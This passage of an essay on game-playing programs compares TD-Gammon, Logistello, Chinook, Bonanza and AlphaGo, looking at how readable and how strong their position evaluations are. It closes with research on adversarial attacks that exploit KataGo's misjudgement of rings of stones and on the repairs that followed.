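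### How TD-Gammon trained itself

Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained neural networks instead. In *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, he trained a network on pairs of possible moves to predict which one an expert preferred. His program Neurogammon, which also learned from expert play, won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad, in London. According to *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989), no learning program had won a tournament before.

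His next program, TD-Gammon, needed no expert examples. It played both sides of each game, always choosing the move its network scored highest, and adjusted the network as it went. The network began with random weights, so the first games were terrible and could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. They still ended, because checkers move backwards only when hit. The dice gave the network a wide range of positions to learn from.

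The training method is called temporal-difference learning, and Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule for changing the weights after each move:

w[t+1] − w[t] = α (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) × (sum over k from 1 to t of λ^(t−k) ∇Y[k])

Here w is the list of weights, Y[t] is the network's estimate of the result at move t, and α sets the size of the step. ∇Y[k] lists how much the estimate at move k would change with a small change in each weight. Suppose the network gives White a 50% chance of winning and, one move later, 60%. The difference is +0.1, so the rule shifts the weights to raise the earlier estimate. It also corrects the estimates before that one, by less the further back they are. If λ is 0.7, the previous position gets 0.7 of the correction and the one before it gets 0.49. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of Y[t+1], and over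 many games the results come to influence even the estimates of opening positions.

TD-Gammon's network was tiny by the standards of today's chess programs. It had one layer of hidden units between its inputs and outputs, and each unit computed a weighted sum of the inputs and converted it to a value between 0 and 1. The first version had 40 hidden units and the next had 80. Four outputs estimated the chances that each side would win an ordinary game or a gammon, which is a win worth double because the loser hasn't taken off any checkers. Tesauro left doubling out of the training, and the program made doubling decisions by putting the network's estimates into a formula from the 1970s.

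In the first few thousand games, the network learned simple ideas, such as hitting the opponent and not leaving blots. Tesauro found that a weighted sum of the raw inputs could express all of these, and that this sum alone played better than a typical human beginner. Later the network learned that the value of a feature depends on its context. Holding the 7 point, just outside a player's home quarter, is useful early on but becomes a liability once the other checkers are home. Berliner had also found that constant weights could not capture this dependence, so he wrote coefficients that varied with context and that people could name. TD-Gammon learned the dependence in its hidden units, which had no such names.

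### Expert features in an opaque network

In his first experiments, Tesauro gave the network only the number of checkers on each point. He then added the hand-made features from Neurogammon, which measured things experts care about, such as the strength of a blockade or the chance of being hit. BKG had terms for both.

| | Raw board only | Raw board and expert features |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from expert games | | Neurogammon: strong intermediate |
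| Learned from self-play | About equal to Neurogammon | TD-Gammon 1.0: far stronger than Neurogammon |

A program trained by self-play played much better than one trained on expert games when both used the same expert features. Even without those features, the self-play program was about as good as the one trained on expert games with them. Adding the features to self-play brought a large gain, but they don't account for all of it. The encyclopedia article *TD Gammon* reports that the version with features also had twice as many hidden units and trained on 300,000 games instead of 200,000.

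Human knowledge therefore made the network stronger without making it readable, as threat inputs later did for Stockfish 18. A person could name the blockade input, but its effect on the score passed through 80 hidden units. An evaluation can also be readable without containing any human knowledge of strategy. Early in its training, TD-Gammon's network learned a weighted sum entirely from self-play, and a person could have written that sum out as a list of values for checkers on particular points.

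Even the hidden units were partly interpretable. Tesauro looked at their weights in the network trained on the raw board and saw orderly patterns, roughly like the features a programmer might have designed. But those patterns didn't explain why the network gave a particular position the score it did.

### How much better the network played

TD-Gammon played several series of games against leading players. The figures below come from Tesauro and *TD Gammon*. As before, a ply is one move by one side.

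| Version | Training games | Search | Opponents | Games | Points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 300,000 | 1 ply | Robertie, Magriel, Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 800,000 | 2 plies | Various top players | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 (1993) | 1.5 million | 2 plies | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 3.1 (1998) | Over 6 million | 3 plies | Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 |

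The samples are too small to rank the versions. Every game is worth at least one point to the winner, so the average over 40 games has a standard error of at least about 0.16 points from luck alone, and doubling the stakes increases it.

Rollouts measure playing strength better than match results do. In a rollout, a program tries each candidate move in a position and plays the game to the end thousands of times with different dice. Comparing the average results shows how many points a player lost by choosing the wrong move. By this measure, version 3.1 of TD-Gammon lost 0.050 points a game through its checker plays, while Malcolm Davis lost 0.183. TD-Gammon had therefore played better than Davis despite losing the series, whereas BKG had beaten Villa despite playing worse. A rollout might favour moves that suit the way its program plays, but Tesauro reports that experts trusted TD-Gammon's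 rollouts almost all the time.

Bill Robertie, a former world champion, put the older programs on the same scale. Tesauro gives his estimates of what each would score per game against world-class players:

| Program | Estimated points per game |
|---|---|
| Most commercial programs | Worse than −1 |
| Best earlier commercial program | −0.66 |
| BKG | −0.3 to −0.4 |
| TD-Gammon 1.0 | −0.2 to −0.25 |
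| TD-Gammon 2.1 | Within a few hundredths of 0 |

The gap between BKG and the first full version of TD-Gammon is only 0.05 to 0.2 points a game, smaller than the gap between BKG and the best commercial program. These figures are one expert's judgements, but they suggest that a readable evaluation from the 1970s came fairly close to a network trained more than a decade later. Neither program searched beyond its own move. TD-Gammon 2.1, which searched deeper and had five times as much training, was much further ahead of BKG.

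BKG may have fallen behind because Berliner set its coefficients by hand, not because people could read it. He wrote in 1980 that it would be better to tune them automatically but that he didn't know how. Tesauro's rule requires only a way to calculate how the score changes when each weight changes slightly. Berliner's functions were smooth arithmetic, so the same rule should have been able to tune them through self-play. A version of BKG trained that way would have been a much fairer opponent for the network.

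### Learning from the network's verdicts

TD-Gammon changed how people played, although nobody could see why it chose its moves. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means moving a single checker to the 5 point, where it is likely to be hit but very useful if it isn't. In 1992 Robertie published a rollout by TD-Gammon in which slotting did worse than "splitting", which means moving one of the two checkers furthest from home. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments. Tesauro reports that slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play by 1995.

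Players drew a more general lesson from a position in the final of the 1988 World Cup. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double four and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon rated a different play higher, one that established a defensive position on a point on the board that experts considered inferior. Its rollout scored that play better by nearly a tenth of a point. Many experts concluded that they had undervalued that point on the board in general, a rule they could state even though they could not read the network's evaluation.

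TD-Gammon's ranking of moves was more reliable than its estimate of who was winning. Its estimate for a single position was commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, which is enough to put the wrong move ahead when two are close. But the positions a player can reach with one roll are so alike that the estimates for them were all off by about the same amount, and the errors cancelled when the program compared them.

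The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess puzzles also learned from examples, but they had only a few puzzles for each idea. Backgammon players could roll out as many positions as they liked and test the results in tournaments for years. This gave them good evidence that a move was right, though they still had to work out the reason for themselves.

Later programs also used Tesauro's approach. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reports that TD-Gammon with a shallow search surpassed the best human players, and that at least two other neural-network programs seemed to have done so too. The leading programs since then, such as the commercial eXtreme Gammon and the free GNU Backgammon, also combine neural networks with a shallow search and look up simple endgames in precomputed tables.

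## Othello, draughts and shogi: learned weights on features people can name

Hans Berliner could name every term in his backgammon evaluation, but he didn't know how to tune the weights automatically. Programmers later did this in Othello, draughts and shogi while keeping the evaluation a simple weighted sum. The tuned evaluations matched or beat hand-written ones in all three games. But they grew to more than a million weights in Othello and more than 40 million in shogi, and a sum of that size is hard to understand even when every term has a plain name.

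### Logistello's pattern tables

Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Michael Buro, who wrote the program Logistello, lists stability, mobility and parity as the most important concepts. A stable disc, such as one in a corner, can no longer change colour. Mobility is the number of moves a player has, and a player with few moves may be forced to give up a corner. Parity concerns who gets the last move in each empty region.

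Logistello began with a few features and weights that Buro set by hand. *Improving Heuristic Mini-Max Search by Supervised Learning* (Buro, 2000) explains that by 1997 the program had no separate terms for stability or mobility. Instead it used patterns, which are fixed groups of squares such as an edge, a diagonal or a three-by-three block in a corner. Each square is black, white or empty, so a corner block has 3⁹ = 19,683 possible arrangements. For each pattern, a table gave a weight to every arrangement that was common enough in the training positions.

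Logistello evaluated a position by looking up the weight of each pattern's current arrangement and adding the weights. The 11 kinds of pattern fit on the board in 46 places, so the value was the sum of 46 table entries and one parity term. The program had separate tables for each of 13 stages of the game, so an arrangement's weight could change as the board filled up.

Buro generated several million training positions from games the program played against itself. Each position had a target value, either the result of perfect play or an estimate of it. Linear regression then found the roughly 1.2 million weights that minimized the total squared error, much like the tuning of chess weights on stored games.

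In August 1997 Logistello won all six games of a match against the world champion, Takeshi Murakami. *Othello man machine match* (Althoefer, 1997) gives the scores of the first three as 48–16, 48–16 and 38–26, with two hours for each side. Logistello ran on an ordinary PC. According to *Frequently asked questions about the match*, Murakami had a better chance to prepare than Kasparov had against Deep Blue, because Buro had published Logistello's methods and hundreds of its games. Even so, Buro writes that the program was never in trouble.

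### What better fitting was worth

Buro writes in *LOGISTELLO* that the tables improved greatly in March 1997, five months before the match. Until then, the program had estimated each table entry separately, then weighted whole patterns against one another and added explicit terms for mobility. The new method fitted all the weights together. Buro compared the old and new evaluations in 140-game tournaments at fixed search depths from 1 to 9 plies, using the same patterns and training positions for both.

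At equal depth, the old evaluation won between 26% and 35% of the games. The average of 31% corresponds to a gap of about 135 Elo points. At the greater depths, the old evaluation needed two extra plies to match the new one, which Buro equates to needing a computer about ten times as fast.

The old entries were easier to interpret because each one reflected only how positions with that arrangement had turned out. In the new tables, the best value for an entry depends on the other entries that tend to occur with it, just as the sign of the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu example depended on the other features. Buro dropped the mobility terms because the tables for rows, columns and diagonals could already express mobility. The changes made Logistello much stronger but somewhat harder to interpret, although its evaluation was still a sum.

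### A small table worked by hand

Suppose an Othello program has just two patterns of three squares each, both including the corner a1. Buro numbers the contents of a square 0 for white, 1 for empty and 2 for black. A pattern's row in the table is then 9 × the first square + 3 × the second + the third. The weights below are invented and measure Black's expected lead in discs.

| Pattern | Contents | Row | Weight |
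|---|---|---|---|
| Edge: a1, b1, c1 | Black, white, empty | 18 + 0 + 1 = 19 | +3 |
| Diagonal: a1, b2, c3 | Black, white, black | 18 + 0 + 2 = 20 | +5 |
| Total | | | +8 |

Anyone can see from the table that the edge contributes 3 discs and the diagonal 5. An Othello player could suggest a reason for the 3. If it is Black's turn, Black can play c1 and flip the disc on b1, and White can never flip either disc. But the table contains only the number, which was fitted by regression to reduce the total error over millions of positions.

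The number also isn't unique. If we add 4 to every edge weight that has a black disc on a1, and subtract 4 from every diagonal weight that has one, the edge contributes 7 and the diagonal 1, and the total is still 8. The total stays the same in every other position too, because a black disc on a1 always counts in both patterns. The program would play the same moves with either set of weights, yet the diagonal looks more important under one set and the edge under the other. No amount of training data can settle which is right, so the split depends on details of the fitting method. Patterns overlap far more in real programs. In the modern program Egaroucid, a square belongs to nearly nine pattern positions on average.

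### Tables and networks in current Othello programs

Early neural networks were weak at Othello. *What a Neural Network Can Learn about Othello* compares three designs, the best of which reached only an intermediate level. Pattern tables continued to do well in research. *Systematic N-tuple Networks for Position Evaluation* (2014) reports that one form of them scored above 90% in a league that was also open to neural networks.

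The strongest playing programs still use tables too. Takuto Yamana, who develops Egaroucid, writes that Edax, long one of the best programs, has kept Logistello's method almost unchanged. In *Egaroucid Technical Explanation*, he describes Egaroucid's evaluation as 64 table entries plus a term for the number of discs the player has. It has separate weights for each of the game's 60 moves, and he trained it on 1.8 billion positions.

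Egaroucid's benchmark page reports a tournament in which the programs looked only one move ahead for most of the game, so the results depended mainly on their evaluations. Egaroucid 7.4.0 scored 0.58, Egaroucid 6.0 scored 0.42 and Edax 4.4 scored 0.40. All three use pattern tables, so the method still had room to improve more than 20 years after Logistello.

Yamana also tried a small network of the kind Stockfish uses, with the 64 squares as input and two layers of 32 units. Its average error was about 5.4 discs, compared with 3.5 for the tables. But the network had only about 5,000 weights, and Yamana thinks a larger one or better inputs might do well. Another strong program, FOREST, already uses a neural network, and Egaroucid's website praises its accuracy. Networks may yet overtake tables in Othello, but they haven't replaced them as they have in chess.

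Othello itself may be part of the reason. An ordinary computer can work out the last 30 moves exactly in about ten seconds or less, so the evaluation matters mainly in the first half of the game. Tables also capture interactions between squares well, because a pattern of ten squares has a separate weight for each combination of their contents. Buro thought that only large neural networks could express as much. There are still signs of a limit. Egaroucid's error on new positions rises after about move 20, which Yamana takes as a sign that his model may be too small.

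He has also used neural networks to produce tables. For a programming contest that limited code to 100,000 characters, he trained a small network for each pattern. At startup, the program ran each network on every possible arrangement of its pattern and stored the outputs in a table. The evaluation was then a sum of table entries, as easy to break down as Logistello's, so a program can use neural networks in training and still have a decomposable evaluation. Yamana found that this method tended to give stronger evaluations from less data.

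### Chinook's hand-tuned weights

Chinook, a draughts program from the University of Alberta, evaluated positions with a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces and kings, trapped kings, and pieces with a clear run to promotion. In 1990 it played an exhibition match against Marion Tinsley, who had dominated the game for decades. Tinsley won one game and the other 13 were draws. Schaeffer, Lake and colleagues (1996), in *CHINOOK The World Man-Machine Checkers Champion*, call this result the closest anyone had come to beating him in a match in over 40 years.

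That year, Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried to tune Chinook's weights automatically with a method from Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue. Nothing they tried worked as well as tuning by hand, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*. The team spent five years on the hand-tuned weights.

Automatic tuning succeeded a decade later. In *Temporal Difference Learning Applied to a High-Performance Game-Playing Program*, Schaeffer, Hlynka and Jussila (2001) used TD-Gammon's training method to learn weights for Chinook, and found that these could compete with the hand-tuned ones. Both sets of weights used the same features, so the comparison was direct. Learning the weights replaced years of work but did not clearly make the program stronger.

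Draughts isn't a sensitive test, though, because two programs could draw most of their games even if one had noticeably better weights. When Tinsley beat Chinook in 1992, he won four games, lost two and drew 33, a gap of only about 18 Elo points. Chinook also looked up the exact result of any position with few enough pieces, so it relied less on its evaluation.

### Bonanza and the growth of shogi tables

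Shogi programs depend more on their evaluation than draughts programs do. Players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, so the pieces never run out and programs can't look up endgames as Chinook did. Material also matters less than in chess. Kunihito Hoki's program Bonanza learned its evaluation from the games of strong players. Hoki's paper *Optimal control of minimax search results to learn positional evaluation* describes a version with more than 10,000 weights, trained on about 60,000 games. Bonanza won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2006.

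Bonanza learned to prefer the moves that experts had played. For each training position, it made a short search after the expert's move and after every other legal move. If d is the score of the expert's move minus the score of another move, that pair adds

penalty = 1 / (1 + e^(0.0273d))

to the total that training tries to reduce. A pawn is worth about 120 on this scale. When the expert's move scores 100 more than the alternative, the penalty is 0.06. It is 0.5 when the two are equal, and 0.94 when the expert's move scores 100 less. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, trained on 368 million such pairs. Their evaluation was the sum of four parts:

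| What each weight describes | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| The value of a type of piece | 13 |
| A king and one other piece on particular squares | 60,876 |
| Both kings and one other piece | 2,425,950 |
| A king and two other pieces | 44,222,454 |

With only the first two parts, the program scored 59% against a 2008 version of GPS Shogi, a lead of about 65 Elo points. GPS Shogi's developers had mostly tuned its evaluation by hand. Both programs examined the same number of positions per move, but they used different searches.

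Adding the largest part made a much bigger difference. At search depths from 2 to 8 plies, the full evaluation won between 75% and 85% of its games against the version with only the first three parts. The extra features added roughly 190 to 300 Elo points, and the evaluation was still a plain sum. Both versions searched to the same depth, so the results don't reflect the extra time the larger tables took.

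Programs with learned evaluations also did better in tournaments. GPS Shogi had a hand-written evaluation until 2008 and didn't finish in the top five in any championship from 2006 to 2008. In 2009 it switched to a variant of Bonanza's method and won. From then until 2013, no program with a conventional hand-written evaluation reached the top five.

The same method improved chess evaluation much less. Hoki and Kaneko added 39,312 learned weights for kings and other pieces to Crafty's hand-written evaluation, and it became only modestly better at predicting strong players' moves and solving problems. They point out that chess already had evaluations good enough to beat grandmasters, while shogi had nothing comparable. Much of Bonanza's advantage may therefore have come from the weakness of the hand-written evaluations it competed with.

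### Trying to read 47 million weights

Bonanza's four parts have about 47 million weights in total, but at most 2,800 apply in any one position. Reading 2,800 weights at one per second would take about three quarters of an hour. Comparing two positions is easier because most of the terms are the same in both and cancel. A shogi set has 38 pieces besides the kings, so an ordinary move changes only about 150 terms, though a king move changes around half of all the terms in a position.

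Single weights are hard to interpret. Hoki and Kaneko plot ten similar weights, including one that applies when a king is on b2, with one gold general beside it on c2 and the other on b4. All ten became negative in training, although gold generals often guard the king. Each general also has its own weight in a smaller table, and the weight for the combination only corrects their sum, so a negative value doesn't mean that the arrangement is bad.

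Even the 13 piece values are puzzling. In one set that Hoki and Kaneko call reasonable, five pieces that move in exactly the same way have different values: 562 for a gold general, 485 for a promoted pawn, 445 for a promoted knight, 387 for a promoted lance and 343 for a promoted silver general. There may be a good reason for the differences, since a captured piece loses its promotion, but the training games may also provide little information about some of these values. Changing the promoted lance's value by 500 altered the training error only a hundredth as much as the same change to the pawn's. Hoki and Kaneko also trained the piece values from 444 random starting points and arrived at several different solutions, so a piece's value may depend partly on where the training started.

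Training did simplify the tables, because a penalty for large weights set 96.3% of the weights to zero and left about 1.7 million. Without the penalty, the program kept getting better at matching the experts' moves in its training games but got worse at matching them in new ones. The simpler evaluation was therefore also more accurate, as Dziugaite and colleagues' argument allows when data are limited, but it was still far too large for anyone to grasp as a whole.

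### Nasu's case against the sum

By 2018 nearly all the top shogi programs used tables like Bonanza's. Nasu (2018), in *EUNN*, objected that a plain sum of table values can't directly express that an arrangement of pieces helps in one situation and is useless in another. Programmers could try other features, but nobody knew of a set that worked better in a sum.

The program Shueso, which finished second in the 2010 championship, used a readable alternative that adjusted the value of its pieces according to the safety of the two kings. Berliner's coefficients in backgammon worked in much the same way. Nasu instead proposed the efficiently updatable neural network that Stockfish later adopted.

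His network had about 32 million weights, fewer than Bonanza's tables had, and he chose its size so that a program could examine as many positions per second as it could with tables. Shogi programs could therefore use a network without making their evaluation larger or slower, but they had to stop scoring a position as a sum of weights, which could be split into named contributions.

Nasu reported no experiments to show how much strength that added, and referred readers to the coming championship. A year later, the champion was YaneuraOu, which Chessprogramming wiki's *NNUE* lists among the programs using his design. A championship tests whole programs, so that win doesn't measure how much the network alone contributed.

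The measurable gains in these games came from improving evaluations that sum weighted features. Fitting the same patterns better added about 135 Elo points in Othello, learned weights roughly matched expert ones in draughts, and including the largest table added 190 to 300 points in shogi. Replacing the sum with another kind of evaluation has shown no clear benefit in Othello. It probably made shogi programs stronger, by an unknown amount, but few people could have followed the sums it replaced.

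## Go: a game in which no hand-written evaluation became strong

Chess and shogi programs had strong readable evaluations before neural networks replaced them, but Go programs never did. Go programs with hand-written evaluations stayed at the level of ordinary club players. In 2006 the leading programs began to replace those evaluations with random playouts, ten years before a neural network helped a program beat one of the world's best professionals.

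### Why a Go position is hard to score

Go players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a board, and the stones never move. Touching stones of one colour form a string. The empty points next to a string are its liberties, and the opponent captures the string by filling the last one. Under Chinese rules, a player's score is the number of points their stones occupy or surround at the end of the game.

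Shannon's chess formula starts with material, and even a program that only counts pieces can play some sort of chess. In Go, all stones are alike and the players add them alternately, so counting them reveals little about who is ahead. The lead depends on which stones will survive. A group is safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. In the middle of a game, many groups don't have two eyes yet, and a program has to work out whether they can make them. Suppose a group of 20 stones is in doubt. Its owner scores at least 20 points there if it lives, and the opponent scores them if it dies, so the margin changes by at least 40 points. Terms for good shape or influence can hardly make up for a mistake of that size.

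Whether a group of stones can be captured may depend on moves far in the future. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the ladder, often the first tactic a beginner learns. The defender has only one way to keep escaping and the attacker has only one way to keep threatening capture, so the same pattern repeats diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. A single stone on the far side of the board can decide whether the group is captured, so an evaluation that looks only at nearby stones will get many ladders wrong.

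Search couldn't make up for a poor evaluation in Go as it did in chess, because Go has far more positions to search. According to *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), a typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 80. One move by each side therefore leads to about 62,500 positions in Go and 1,200 in chess.

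GNU Go, a free program, combined hand-written patterns with local searches to decide which groups of stones would survive. Silver's team included it in a tournament to test their own program, AlphaGo. Amateur ranks in Go count down to 1 kyu as players improve, then up from 1 dan. The ranks below are the highest each program had reached on the Go server KGS.

| Program | How it judged positions | Rank | Elo |
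|---|---|---|---|
| GNU Go 3.8 | Hand-written knowledge | 5 kyu | 431 |
| Pachi | Playouts | 2 dan | 1298 |
| Zen | Playouts | 6 dan | 1888 |
| Crazy Stone | Playouts | 6 dan | 1929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | Playouts and neural networks | | 2890 |

Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, is rated 2908 on this scale. GNU Go was therefore about 1,500 points below the best playout programs and 2,500 below him. Estimates of gaps this large are rough, and GNU Go ran on one processor while Crazy Stone used 32. But more processors alone would be very unlikely to close a gap that large.

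### Finishing the game at random

A playout avoids having to evaluate an unfinished position by playing the game to the end. The program chooses moves more or less at random for both sides until the board is full enough to score, then counts the result. If Black wins 600 of 1,000 playouts from a position, the position's value for Black is 0.6. Backgammon programs use rollouts in the same way, but the dice provide the variety.

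Averaging playouts produced only weak amateur play, because random players miss nearly every threat. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, made playouts much more useful. The program keeps a tree of the moves it has tried and starts more playouts from those that have done well, so the averages gradually reflect better play. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) recalls how strange this seemed to researchers who had learned that a program must check every move, since the new method deliberately skips some. The method worked much better than minimax in Go, but progress stalled for years around the level of strong amateurs.

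A playout value is easy to understand as a total because it is the share of games won. Unlike Stockfish's old table, though, it has no named parts. A person could replay any of the 1,000 games, but the average does not show how many points Black lost because of a weak group. Go programs had thus given up named evaluation terms well before they adopted deep networks.

### Move patterns with ratings

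Named features remained useful for suggesting moves. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, found a way to learn their importance from strong players' games, which he described in *Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (2007). He treated each choice of move as a contest that the chosen move had won against all the other legal moves. Each move is a team of features, every feature has a rating γ (gamma), and the team's rating is the product of its members' ratings:

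probability of a move = γ(move) / sum of γ over all legal moves

An Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀ γ, so multiplying the ratings is the same as adding Elo points. Coulom's own example looks like this, with the Elo points added:

| Feature of the move | γ | Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Extends a string that the opponent has just threatened to capture | 11.37 | +422 |
| Is at distance two from the edge | 1.49 | +69 |
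| Is diagonally next to the opponent's last move | 2.84 | +181 |
| Is directly next to the player's own last move | 3.08 | +195 |
| Is on a point that either side may end up owning | 1.41 | +60 |
| Whole move | 209 | +928 |

If the ratings of all the legal moves added up to 800, this move's predicted probability would be 209/800, or 26%.

Many of these numbers match advice that a Go player would recognise. Extending a threatened string has a rating of 11.37, but only 0.70 if the string is caught in a ladder, because extending it then usually loses more stones. A move that lets the opponent capture the stone just played has a rating of 0.06. Although the system was decomposable in Lipton's sense, it also had ratings for 16,780 shapes, which made it much too large for a person to remember.

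Coulom trained it on only 652 games, in about an hour. In new games, its top choice matched the strong player's move 34.9% of the time, the best rate in the academic literature at that point, although other researchers had used different test games. Always playing the top choice still made what Coulom called "a terribly weak Go player", with some good-looking moves and some huge blunders. The ratings were valuable only in combination with playouts. He tested them in Crazy Stone against GNU Go 3.6, with 170 games per version on a small board and 192 on a full one:

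| Use of patterns in Crazy Stone | Wins, 9×9 board | Wins, 19×19 board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 0% |
| To choose moves in playouts | 68.2% | 0% |
| Also to limit which moves the search tries | 90.6% | 37.5% |
| The same, with four times as long to think | | 57.1% |

On the full board, Coulom's program won no games with better playouts alone. It started to win when it used readable ratings to choose which moves to search first. Coulom suspected that his main assumption, that the Elo ratings of features add up, was wrong, and suggested rating common pairs of features separately. Nasu later raised a similar objection to summing features in shogi programs.

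### Patterns and networks inside AlphaGo

AlphaGo contained both kinds of move chooser. A fast policy, which added up learned weights for small patterns much as Coulom's did, chose the moves in the playouts. A deep neural network, called the policy network, suggested moves for the search. Both learned to predict experts' moves.

| Move chooser | Expert moves predicted | Time per position |
|---|---|---|
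| Small patterns | 24.2% | 0.002 milliseconds |
| Network used in matches | 55.4% | 4.8 milliseconds |
| Larger network, averaged over eight rotations and reflections | 57.0% | 55.3 milliseconds |

In their main text, Silver and colleagues report 57.0% and 3 milliseconds for the network, but their detailed results show that no single version achieved both. The network was still far more accurate than the pattern policy and thousands of times slower. Readable features could do better than the pattern policy, which was built for speed. Coulom's fuller set of features had reached 34.9%, though on different games.

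The network's inputs included hand-designed features, such as liberties and the outcomes of ladders, but these added little to its accuracy. It predicted 57.0% of moves correctly with the full set of inputs, and a version that received only the board and the recent moves predicted 55.7%.

To evaluate a position, AlphaGo combined a second network, the value network, with the result of a playout:

V = (1 − λ)v + λz

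Here v is the value network's estimate, z is the playout's result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and λ is ½. Setting λ to 1 leaves only playouts, and setting it to 0 leaves only the network. The researchers tested all three settings on one machine with five seconds per move. They then repeated the tests with a pattern-based policy in place of the policy network:

| Evaluation | Elo with policy network | Elo with patterns instead |
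|---|---|---|
| Playouts only | 2416 | 1457 |
| Value network only | 2177 | 1655 |
| Both | 2890 | 2077 |

In AlphaGo, adding the value network to playouts gained 474 Elo points when the policy network chose the moves to search. Replacing patterns with the policy network in the full program gained 813 points. The network that proposed moves therefore contributed more strength than the one that evaluated positions.

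Playouts alone did better than the value network alone, which is surprising because the network predicted the results of expert games more accurately than fast playouts did. The difference may be smaller than the 239 points between their ratings, which also reflect results against other programs. When the two versions played each other, the one with playouts won 61% of the games, which corresponds to a gap of about 78 points. Silver and colleagues say that combining the two helps because they have different weaknesses. The network approximates the result of strong play, while a playout gives the exact result of weak play.

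The version of AlphaGo with patterns and playouts but no networks was the most readable and, at 1457, the weakest. But it was a poor example of a program without deep networks. Crazy Stone, another such program, was rated 1929, and AlphaGo's playouts used less human knowledge than those of the best earlier programs. The 961 points between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo are therefore a fairer estimate of the gap, though AlphaGo also had eight graphics processors. None of these versions used a hand-written evaluation, so the tests can't show how much weaker one would have made the program.

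AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016. Its successors dropped playouts and learned from games against themselves, as AlphaZero did in chess.

### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudged

KataGo, an open-source program trained in this way, plays far better than any human. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat it. This attacker played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies, but couldn't see the network's weights. An early attacker got KataGo to pass too soon, which a hand-written rule then prevented. The next attacker, trained with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, found a weakness that was harder to fix.

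The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions per move, which is already enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker plays Go poorly enough to lose to human amateurs.

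People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS more than 90% of the time without computer help. In the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek gives Pelrine's record against a strong program as 14 wins in 15 games. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players repeated the attack against several other leading programs.

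David Wu, who wrote KataGo, suspects that the network miscounts liberties. He thinks information passes from stone to stone along a string and, in a ring, returns to where it started without the network recognising this. Suppose a ring with three liberties is in a capturing race against a string inside it with four. If the network counts the ring's liberties twice, it gets six and evaluates the losing race as a win for the ring.

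### Repairs that held only until the next attack

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from hand-picked positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and the attacker won 47% of 400 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. In each of nine rounds, they trained an attacker to beat KataGo and trained KataGo to defend itself. They also trained a new program with a transformer, a network design that lets each point on the board draw directly on information from every other point. The standard design passes information only between neighbouring points, which Wu thought might be the cause of the weakness.

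| Repaired program | Positions examined per move | Wins for a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

These attackers all used rings. Another attacker used a different trick and beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo examined only 512 positions per move. It got KataGo to give up two stones for no reason and then rely on a recapture that the rules forbade. Each repair worked well against the attacks used in training, and some made new attacks take more computation to find, but the networks didn't learn a general rule about rings. Tseng and colleagues note that human amateurs learn this rule easily, and that the variations that beat the repaired programs look much alike to a person.

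A newer design mixes the two kinds of network. In the 2025 conference paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a standard network and a mixed one on the same million human games. In 24 games from the original attacker, the mixed network reduced what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. It also judged ladders correctly 80% of the time, compared with 59% for the standard network. These results are encouraging, but earlier repairs also did well against known attacks. Finding out whether this repair lasts would require training an attacker against the mixed network.

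### Would a readable evaluation have exposed the fault?

Wu had noticed the problem around 2020 or 2021, well before anyone attacked KataGo. KataGo's network predicts the winner and also who will own each point at the end of the game, which a user can display as a map. Wu edited positions one connection at a time and watched the map. Large errors appeared only when he added a connection that closed a ring. He found the same misjudgement in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs.

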